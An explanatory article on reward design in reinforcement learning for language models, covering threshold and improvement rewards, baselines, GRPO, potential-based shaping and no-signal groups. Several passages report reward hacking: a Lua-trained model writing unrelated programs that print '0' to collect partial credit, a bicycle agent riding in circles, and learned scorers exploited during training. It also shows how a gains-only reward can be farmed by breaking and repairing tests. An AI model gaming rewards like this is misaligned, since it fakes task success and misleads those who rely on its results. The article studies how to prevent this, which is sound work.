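# Rewarding improvement or rewarding a fixed threshold: how the choice shapes what a trained model learns

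## What a reward does in training, and two ways to set it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve its mathematics and programming and to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. The algorithm works from the reward alone, without a correct answer to copy, so what the model learns depends heavily on the scoring rule.

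A reward rule can give credit for reaching a fixed standard or for improving on an earlier level. A school faces the same choice when it decides whether to offer a prize for marks above 90 or for the largest rise in marks since last term. Pupils may well study differently for the two prizes.

A language model is given a programming problem with ten tests. Its first program passes four, and its second attempt passes seven. One common rule rewards only programs that pass every test, so both earn nothing. Another rewards the fraction of tests passed, so they earn 0.4 and 0.7. A rule that rewards improvement gives the second program 0.3 for passing three more tests than the first.

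### How a reward changes a model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The algorithm takes a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one or more answers, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters slightly. The loop then repeats with the updated model, often for thousands of batches or more.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $R(x,y)$ for its reward. The model with parameters $\theta$ gives each answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$; researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Training aims to make the average reward large:

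$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x,y)]$$

The direction in which this average rises fastest is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Training samples an answer, finds the small change in the parameters that would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. It repeats this for many answers, averages the results, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction of the average. An answer with reward 1 becomes more likely, one with reward 0 contributes nothing to the update, and one with a negative reward becomes less likely.

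The formula follows from one step of calculus. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so each term is still weighted by its answer's probability, and we can estimate the sum by sampling answers from the model. The algorithm therefore never has to differentiate the reward. Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the method works even when the reward arrives late or comes from a simulator. The reward can also come from a compiler or a person's judgment.

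The method is also crude. In its simplest form, it scores a whole answer with one number and applies that number to every word. If a 200-line program passes its tests, training makes all 200 lines more likely, including any that didn't help it pass.

### Baselines and group averages

Estimates of the policy gradient are noisy, because each one rests on a small number of sampled answers. The usual remedy is a baseline, a number $b$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before it multiplies:

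$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Subtracting $b$ does not change the average gradient if $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. The extra term is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities of all possible answers. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

For example, suppose a model writes a working program with probability 0.2, earning a reward of 1, and otherwise writes a broken one, earning 0. Without a baseline, a working sample contributes 5 to the estimated gradient with respect to that probability and a broken one contributes 0, which averages to 1. With a baseline of 0.2, the contributions are 4 and 0.25. The average is still 1, but the variance falls from 4 to 2.25. The model's own average reward is a natural choice of baseline. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based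 Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver (2013) studied algorithms that discount future rewards and found that the constant baseline with the least variance approaches the long-term average reward as the bias from discounting goes to zero.

For some years the standard algorithm for language models, PPO, obtained its baseline from an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learned to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced this network with a cheaper device, group-relative training, or GRPO. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group:

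$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$, the advantage, replaces $R - b$ in the gradient. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a larger model to reason at length, used 16. GRPO has since become a popular choice for reasoning tasks. Only the subtraction is a baseline. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that dividing by the standard deviation steadies the gradients but may introduce bias.

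GRPO compares each answer with the average of a group that the same model wrote at the same moment, so an answer's advantage doesn't measure whether the model has improved. Suppose four programs for the same problem pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 tests. Their average is 4, so the program that passes 6 gets a positive advantage. After further training, the model writes four programs that each pass 7. All of them beat every program in the earlier group, but each has an advantage of zero because it equals its own group's average (a no-signal group). If the model then gets worse and its programs pass 1, 1, 1 and 3 tests, the last one gets a positive advantage even though it passes fewer tests than three of the four original programs.

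### Verifiers and reward hacking

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* used simple rules as verifiers. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could check it, and a compiler ran its code against prepared tests. Training with these rules, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

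A verifier checks less than its designers care about. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the algorithm uses, from the ground truth reward, which would capture exactly what people want. Checkers for mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. Tests for code are always incomplete. The gap between the two rewards leaves room for reward hacking, raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

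*Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write in less common programming languages, trained a small model on problems in the language Lua. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong result. The total reward from 0.2 scores rose faster than the total from full solutions. The model began to announce a "draft" and then write a program unrelated to the problem, such as one that only printed "0". It fully solved far fewer problems than a sister model.

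Learned scorers can have the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* did not use them for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them in large training runs. It used them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

### The two rewards defined

Let $f(y)$ be the level of an output, that is, how good it is on some score at one moment. For the coding model, $f$ is the share of tests that a program passes. A threshold reward compares the level with a fixed standard $T$:

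$$R_{\text{threshold}}(y) = 1 \text{ if } f(y) \ge T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An improvement reward subtracts a reference level $b$:

$$R_{\text{improvement}}(y) = f(y) - b$$

With $T = 1$, the threshold reward is all-or-nothing, which is the usual choice for code. Partial credit is a graded reward for part of a task. In its simplest form, the reward equals $f$, with no threshold or reference level. The two programs from the example receive the following rewards.

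| Reward | First program, 4 of 10 | Second program, 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing ($T = 1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 6 of 10 ($T = 0.6$) | 0 | 1 |
| Partial credit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Improvement on the previous attempt | no earlier attempt | 0.3 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives both programs the same reward, whereas a threshold of six tests gives the second program the full reward even though it is unfinished. Partial credit ranks the programs in the expected order but also gives the first one some reward. The improvement reward depends on how many tests passed before. Rises from 0 to 3, from 4 to 7 and from 7 to 10 all receive 0.3, although only the last solves the problem. A drop from 7 to 4 receives −0.3.

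Designers have tried other ways of grading partial success. *RefineRL* (2026) runs the tests in order, counts those passed before the first failure, and squares that number as a share of all the tests. If all the failures come at the end, the two programs score 0.16 and 0.49. Improving from 4 tests to 7 then adds 0.33 to the reward, while improving from 7 to 10 adds 0.51. A program that fails the first test scores zero, however many others it passes. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives each test its own weight, so that hard tests can count for more than easy ones, and treats the plain share of tests passed as the special case of equal weights.

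### Where the reference level comes from

A threshold reward needs one number, $T$, while an improvement reward needs a source for $b$, and the choice of source can change the reward for the same program.

The reference level may come from the previous step of the same piece of work. If the model builds its second program through a series of edits, an edit that raises the number of passing tests from 5 to 7 earns 0.2. Or the reference level may come from the previous attempt, as in the table, where the second program earns 0.3. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward based on this kind of comparison for models that get two tries at each problem.

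Designers can also take $b$ from the learner's recent results. If the model has lately averaged 0.65 on similar problems, a program that passes 7 tests gets a reward of only 0.05, and once the average rises above 0.7, the same program gets a negative reward. A related scheme gives a reward of 1 whenever the level beats the recent average, so the threshold moves as the algorithm recomputes that average. Designers can also take $b$ from another model's output. If that model's program passes 8 tests, the program that passes 7 gets a reward of −0.1.

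In the remaining case, the learner acts as a tutor to a second model, and the reference level is that model's earlier score. For example, if the tutor writes a hint and the second model goes from 4 passing tests to 7, the tutor receives a reward of 0.3, even though the second model wrote the program.

All of these look like subtracting a baseline, and some are equivalent to it. The rival program's score is fixed before the learner starts to write, so subtracting it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But the learner also wrote the previous attempt, so it can affect that score. If the reward is only the difference between the two scores and training applies it to both attempts, a first program that passes no tests leads to a higher reward than one that passes four, because the second program then gets 0.7 instead of 0.3. Cho and colleagues warn of this. Whether a reference level changes what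 the model learns depends largely on whether the learner can affect it, though some improvement rewards provably leave the best behaviour unchanged even when it can.

### Four questions to ask of a reward

When choosing among these designs, it helps to ask whether training is stable, where effort goes, how the reward can be gamed, and how well it can be measured.

Training is stable when the gradients are steady enough for the model to keep improving. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal on a problem the model never solves. A reference level based on the model's own results shifts during training, so the same program can earn a positive reward one week and a negative one the next.

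Effort here means which problems, and which parts of a problem, training improves. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions in the same answer, one of which might be to begin with a verb. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving partial credit of 0.5 for each could leave it following only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In some runs, though, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

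A threshold reward can be gamed at one point, the verifier, because any output the verifier wrongly accepts earns the full reward. An improvement reward has the same weakness wherever a verifier measures performance, and it may have a second, since lowering the reference level raises the reward just as improving the output does.

A reward can be inaccurate even when nothing exploits it. Li and colleagues found that the share of tests a program passes is an unreliable measure of how close it is to being correct. A program that needs one small repair may fail many tests, while a brute-force program that will never be right passes most of them. In their experiments, partial credit sped up early learning for a model with 7 billion parameters but made little difference by the end, when its programs passed all tests on the first try 40.9% of the time, against 40.6% under all-or-nothing reward.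 For a model with 4 billion parameters, partial credit did worse, at 44.2% against 46.4%. An improvement reward based on the same score has the same fault, and because it is the difference between two measurements, errors in either one also affect it.

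## When paying for improvement changes what is optimal

A reference level that the model cannot influence, such as the score of another model's finished program, acts as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so on average the improvement reward trains the model the same way as plain partial credit. Under group-relative training, the two rewards give the same gradient even for a single group of answers. If the other program passes 8 of 10 tests, subtracting 0.8 from every reward in a group also lowers the group's mean by 0.8, so the advantages don't change.

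This equivalence holds only when the reference level is subtracted from the score. If the model earns 1 for beating the other program and 0 otherwise, the reference level becomes a threshold, and a winning program that passes nine tests earns as much as one that passes ten. The equivalence can also fail when the model produces the reference level itself, for example when it can deliberately write a worse first answer. An agent that works in steps always produces its own reference level, because each step starts from the level its earlier steps reached.

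### Signed changes, gains and records

Consider a coding agent that edits a program several times before submitting it. Let $f_0$ be the number of tests that pass at the start and $f_t$ the number that pass after edit $t$. If each edit earns the change it makes, with losses counted as negative, the rewards for $T$ edits add up to

$$(f_1 - f_0) + (f_2 - f_1) + \dots + (f_T - f_{T-1}) = f_T - f_0$$

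Each intermediate level is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the final level minus the starting level, $f_0$. The agent cannot control $f_0$, so it gets the largest total by reaching the highest final level. Breaking a test lowers the reference level for the next edit, but the agent loses reward for breaking it, and repairing it only restores that reward.

A designer who prefers not to punish an edit that breaks something can leave out the negative rewards. Another option is to reward the agent only for the amount by which it beats its own best level so far. The table compares these rules with the signed version on three sequences of edits. It also includes a one-time threshold reward of 1 for passing three tests.

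| Tests passing, from the start | Signed changes | Gains only | New records only | Threshold of 3, checked at any time | Threshold of 3, checked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Under the gains-only rule, the sequence that ends with a single test passing earns the most reward of these sequences. Total gains equal the net change plus total losses, here 1 plus 4, so every test that the agent breaks and then repairs adds to its reward. Two more edits that repair two tests and break them again would add another 2, and the agent could repeat them without limit.

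The record-only rule closes this loophole, since repairing a test that passed before sets no record. Its rewards also telescope, but they sum to the best level the agent ever reached minus the starting level. The rule therefore rewards an agent for reaching a high level once, but not for staying there. This hardly matters if the system saves and submits the best program. It matters if the system submits the agent's final program, because a run with levels 0, 3, 1, 3, 1 earns the same reward as one with levels 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 but ends with a worse program.

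Rewarding only new records has an advantage when a program must get worse before it can improve. Suppose one edit takes the program from 4 passing tests to 1, and a second takes it to 8. A signed reward, which counts losses as well as gains, gives −3 and then 7, while a record-only reward gives 0 and then 4. Both add up to 4, but under the signed reward, an agent that has not yet discovered the second edit learns to avoid the first. The record-only reward requires the agent to keep track of its best level, because the same edit to the same program may earn something one time and nothing another. And when measurements are noisy, a lucky high score stays as the record.

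If the agent earns the threshold reward for passing three tests at any point, all three sequences get the same reward, and once the agent has passed three it has no reason to keep them passing or to pass more. Checking only at the end gives it a reason to keep three tests passing, but passing a fourth still earns nothing extra.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding improvement with rewarding the current level at every step. Rewarding the current level would give a total of 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 on the first sequence in the table, but only 4 on the last. It favours time spent at a high level, so reaching 4 late brings less total reward than moving between 3 and 1 from the start.

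*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of gains-only reward. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the reward function favoured this behaviour (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

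When the bicycle circles its starting point at a radius of 20 metres and the goal is far away, it moves about 40 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and 40 metres away on the other. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, every lap would earn 40 metres' worth of reward. If moving away were penalised at the same rate, each full lap would earn zero. If the bicycle were rewarded only for getting closer than it had ever been, it would earn reward for the first 20 metres of approach and nothing on later laps.

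### Adding improvement to a task reward

Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach its goal, and rewarded it for getting closer as a guide. Designers often add this kind of reward, called a shaping reward, when the reward for the task itself arrives too rarely for an agent to learn from it. The agent may then collect the shaping reward instead of doing the task.

The theory describes a task as a series of states. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives the task reward $R$. A reward $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward. The designer also chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns each state a number. For the coding agent, it could be the share of tests that the current program passes.

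Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the environment:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is a signed improvement reward in which the new level counts for slightly less than the old one. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards telescope:

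$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task continues forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount and cannot change which policy has the highest total.

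Another proof works one action at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation writes $Q(s,a)$ as the expected reward for the action plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the task with shaping, and its solution is

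$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state has the same $\Phi(s)$ subtracted from its value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to the values under any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

His slides include a small example, a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each ordinary move earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Adding 3 to the reward for every ordinary move towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The agent then gains 1 from each step forward and back, so it can always increase its total reward by adding another such pair before it finishes. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a step back is worth −4 and the pair totals −2, as it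 did without shaping.

In policy-gradient training, potential shaping acts as a baseline. Some algorithms multiply each action's update by the total reward from that action onwards. Shaping lowers this total by $\Phi(s)$, which the action cannot affect because the agent was already in state $s$ when it chose, so the expected gradient stays the same. If a group-relative algorithm scores each whole attempt only by its undiscounted total reward, and all attempts start from the same state, shaping has no effect. Every attempt loses the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

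Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state. Jenner and colleagues extended this to cases where the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might still be able to control which of the remaining states it reaches. Gains-only rewards do not have the required form because they add up to a positive total over a loop that returns to the same state, whereas differences in any potential cancel around a loop when there is no discounting.

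### Endings and discounts

Most training episodes are finite, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a potential in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the condition also applies when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. The reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Without discounting, any value shared by all terminal states would also work, since it would add the same constant to every path. The proof then also requires every policy to eventually reach a terminal state.

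A coding agent shows what can go wrong. Suppose it earns 1 if its submitted program passes all ten tests, and the designer adds to this reward the signed change in the share of tests passed, without discounting. The agent starts with a program that passes no tests and can take a cautious or a bold approach. The cautious approach always ends with nine tests passing, while the bold one ends with all ten passing 30% of the time and none otherwise.

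| Reward | Cautious approach | Bold approach |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Task reward plus signed changes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The same, with zero potential after submission | 0 | 0.3 |

Adding the signed changes makes the cautious approach optimal, even though that approach never solves the task. Setting the potential to zero after submission subtracts 0.9 if nine tests pass and 1 if ten pass, which restores the original totals.

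If a potential drops to zero at the end, its changes cannot be the only reward, because every path from the same start would earn the same total. For example, the signed changes in the levels 0, 3, 1, 3, 1 add up to 1, and subtracting the final potential of 1 would bring the total to zero. A designer who wants the highest final level should therefore not subtract the final potential, while one who wants to guide the agent towards a separate goal should subtract it.

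The factor $\gamma$ in the shaping reward matters too. Suppose a task discounts future rewards but the designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. An agent that raises the potential by 1 and lowers it again on the next step gains 1 and then loses 1, but the loss is discounted to $\gamma$. The cycle gives a net reward of $1 - \gamma$, or 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. With the correct formula, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, an agent that starts the same cycle at zero potential gains $\gamma$ and then loses 1. That loss is also discounted to $\gamma$, so the net reward is zero.

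Leaving $\gamma$ out of the formula can also stop an agent from finishing. Suppose the agent is in a state with potential 2, next to a goal worth 1 with potential zero. Without $\gamma$, finishing earns 1 − 2 = −1 and waiting earns 0, so the agent does best to wait forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ in the formula, finishing still earns −1, but each step of waiting earns −0.02. Waiting forever then earns a discounted total of −2, so finishing is better.

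Problems also arise when the agent learns the potential during training. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, examined a method that turned any expert advice into a potential over pairs of states and actions. Its inventors had claimed that the method preserved the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. When the potential depends on the action, actions in the same state can lose different amounts of value, which can change their ranking. A correction restored the original optimum in their experiments, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

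Müller and Kudenko note that potentials depending only on the state can change during training without losing the guarantee. But a changing reward can still disturb the learner. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists the relation between a shaping reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as an unresolved question.

### The same optimum at different speeds

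The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, but an agent may take a very long time to find one. Many algorithms learn by estimating $Q$ for each action and correcting the estimate after each step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent shaped with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi$. How useful the potential is therefore depends on the initial estimates it is added to.

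Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. The natural ideal is to set $\Phi(s)$ to the highest expected total reward that the agent can earn from state $s$. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one, so trying each action once would seem to be enough. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 by 25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. Starting from zero, it converged quickly but took many more steps to settle. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If they start too low, the agent may keep choosing a poor action that it happened to try early.

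Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This keeps the states in the same order but shifts every shaping reward before the last step. On another grid task with a reward only at the goal, they tested several constants with initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the constant that cancelled it led to an optimal policy within 250,000 steps. On a version where each step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant worked very quickly in some runs but failed in others. The constant had made ending an episode attractive wherever that happened, so some agents kept returning to a square where training had once cut an episode short.

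A further problem is that a small improvement can earn a negative reward. If the potential is positive and rises by $\delta$, the shaping reward is negative whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rise from 50 to 50.5 gets a reward of 0.99 × 50.5 − 50, or about −0.005. The optimal policy doesn't change, since later rewards make up the difference, but early in training the agent may avoid helpful actions.

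Inaccurate potentials can still be useful. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained agents to control robot arms on tasks such as opening a window or a microwave. The agents earned a task reward only when the object was in its goal position. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared pairs of camera images and picked the one closer to the goal. A smaller model learned a potential from these choices. Müller and Kudenko kept the potential's maximum at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal would still earn a net reward when the potential dropped to zero.

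On the five tasks in their main comparison, agents learned faster with this potential than with the task reward alone. Adding a score learned from such comparisons directly to the task reward, without taking differences, interfered with good policies on three of the five. The comparisons were often wrong. For pressing a button, only 59.4% were right, compared with 49.5% for always picking the same side, but the agents still learned faster than with a detailed hand-designed reward.

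Müller and Kudenko then varied the accuracy by replacing the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They ran a door-opening task 20 times at each rate. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, and among better-than-chance labels, the gains started at 60% accuracy. When most labels were wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than agents trained without a potential. The agents still learned to open the door when every label was wrong, because the misleading potential had not changed which policy was optimal. However, these tasks last only a few hundred steps, and learning was slower and less reliable in the more cluttered kitchen scenes.

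In longer episodes, guaranteeing that shaping preserves the optimal policy can hurt performance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several safe forms of shaping on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare. Agents usually learn the game with an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus can change the optimal policy, and agents that receive it tend to seek out risky situations. The safe methods give the agent the bonus, then take it back later or phase it out. None of them scored higher than the ordinary bonus alone.

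One method subtracts all the bonuses at once at the end of the episode. Because discounting shrinks a late penalty, the method has to enlarge it to compensate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, the final penalty is about 23,000 times the discounted value of the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues ran each of two versions only once, and neither agent ever scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties, but over ten runs per version the scores were still significantly lower than with the ordinary bonus. A method proposed by Behboudian and colleagues steadily reduces the bonus to zero. Its agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus ran out halfway through training, and never recovered.

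Forbes and colleagues' method keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. It bases the correction on the agent's estimates of how much each action is worth in the game, so it can preserve the optimum without taking the form of a potential difference. A version that introduced the correction gradually scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus over 20 runs. The method's guarantee is weaker in practice than the one for potentials because the proof relies on accurate estimates and assumes that training will not settle on a policy that a small change would improve.

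## Fixed thresholds: how much a pass-or-fail reward teaches

Developers who train language models on mathematics and code often use a plain pass-or-fail threshold instead of shaping or an improvement reward. With this threshold, the model learns only from the contrast between answers that pass and answers that fail, so it learns most from tasks it sometimes passes.

### Variance and no-signal groups

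Let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a task, the probability that one sampled answer earns the reward. The average reward is then $p$. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\text{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends.

The same quantity scales the update. With $p$ as the baseline, a passing answer has a weight of $1-p$ and a failing answer a weight of $-p$. Passing answers make up a share $p$ of the samples and failing answers the rest, so the policy gradient becomes

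$$\nabla_\theta J = p(1-p)\,(g_{\text{pass}} - g_{\text{fail}})$$

Here $g_{\text{pass}}$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over passing answers, and $g_{\text{fail}}$ is the average over failing ones.

Group-relative training works from a sample of $G$ answers. If the answers are independent, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a no-signal group is therefore

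$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this chance for groups of 8, of 16 (as in *DeepSeek-R1*) and of 64 (as in *DeepSeekMath*).

| Pass rate | Variance | No signal, $G = 8$ | No signal, $G = 16$ | No signal, $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
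| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help with hard tasks, but at a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 answers to be more likely than not to contain a signal. An average pass rate can also hide how many groups have no signal. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average pass rate of 50%, yet none of its groups contain a signal.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the share of prompts on which a model earned no reward at all. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 41.7% before training to 39.3% after one pass through the data on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, it fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%.

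### One task from first success to mastery

If a model solves a programming task 1% of the time and its attempts are sampled in groups of eight, about one group in 13 contains a passing program. When exactly one program passes, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing program gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failing program gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large weight, but in the other 12 groups every program fails, so every advantage is zero.

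At a pass rate of 50%, nearly every group gives a signal, and in a group with four passes, each pass gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1. At 95%, two groups in three contain no failure and so give no signal. When a group contains a single failure, the failing program gets −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38. At 99%, only one group in 13 gives a signal again, but by then the model has little left to learn about passing the task.

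The slow start takes up much of the training time. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ controls the pass rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Plain policy-gradient training moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of this curve, $p(1-p)$, so $p$ rises in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$. In this simple model, the climb from 1% to 5% takes 77% of the time it takes to get from 1% to 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers that share to 58% when groups are large.

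Real models show a similar pattern. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to produce one film quotation and rewarded only outputs that contained it exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model that produced the quotation 3.5% of the time at the start made no visible progress for 40 steps, then climbed to 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that started at 0.3% ended at 0.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training never produced it afterwards.

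No-signal groups can even make a model worse. Many GRPO set-ups penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty still applies when all the rewards in a group are equal. Agrawal and colleagues point out that on hard prompts the penalty may then be the only thing changing the model, and may cause it to unlearn.

### Dropping groups and selecting tasks

In GRPO, a no-signal group adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient but still takes up space in the batch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *DAPO* that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, generates answers to extra prompts, discards every group in which all answers pass or all fail, and continues until the batch is full.

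A model with 32 billion parameters scored 50% on the 2024 AIME with dynamic sampling and 42% without it. Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling after four other changes to GRPO, so it may add more or less than eight points on its own. The AIME also has only 30 problems, although they averaged the score over 32 attempts at each problem.

The obvious drawback is the extra sampling. If 77.5% of prompts bring no reward, as on DAPO-MATH, the system must sample at least 4.4 prompts for each one it keeps. Yu and colleagues found that the extra sampling barely affected total training time, because generation time depended mostly on the longest answers and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score.

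*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. With groups of eight answers, dynamic sampling used substantially more compute and did not raise accuracy. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the removal of correct answers from a group, after which the algorithm can compare only bad ones. The filter in *DAPO* keeps or drops whole groups, so the two experiments may not have tested the same method.

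Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, studied filtering without GRPO's group averages. They used plain policy-gradient training with no baseline and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A group of entirely wrong answers therefore still changes the model, by making each of them less likely. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, drops groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong.

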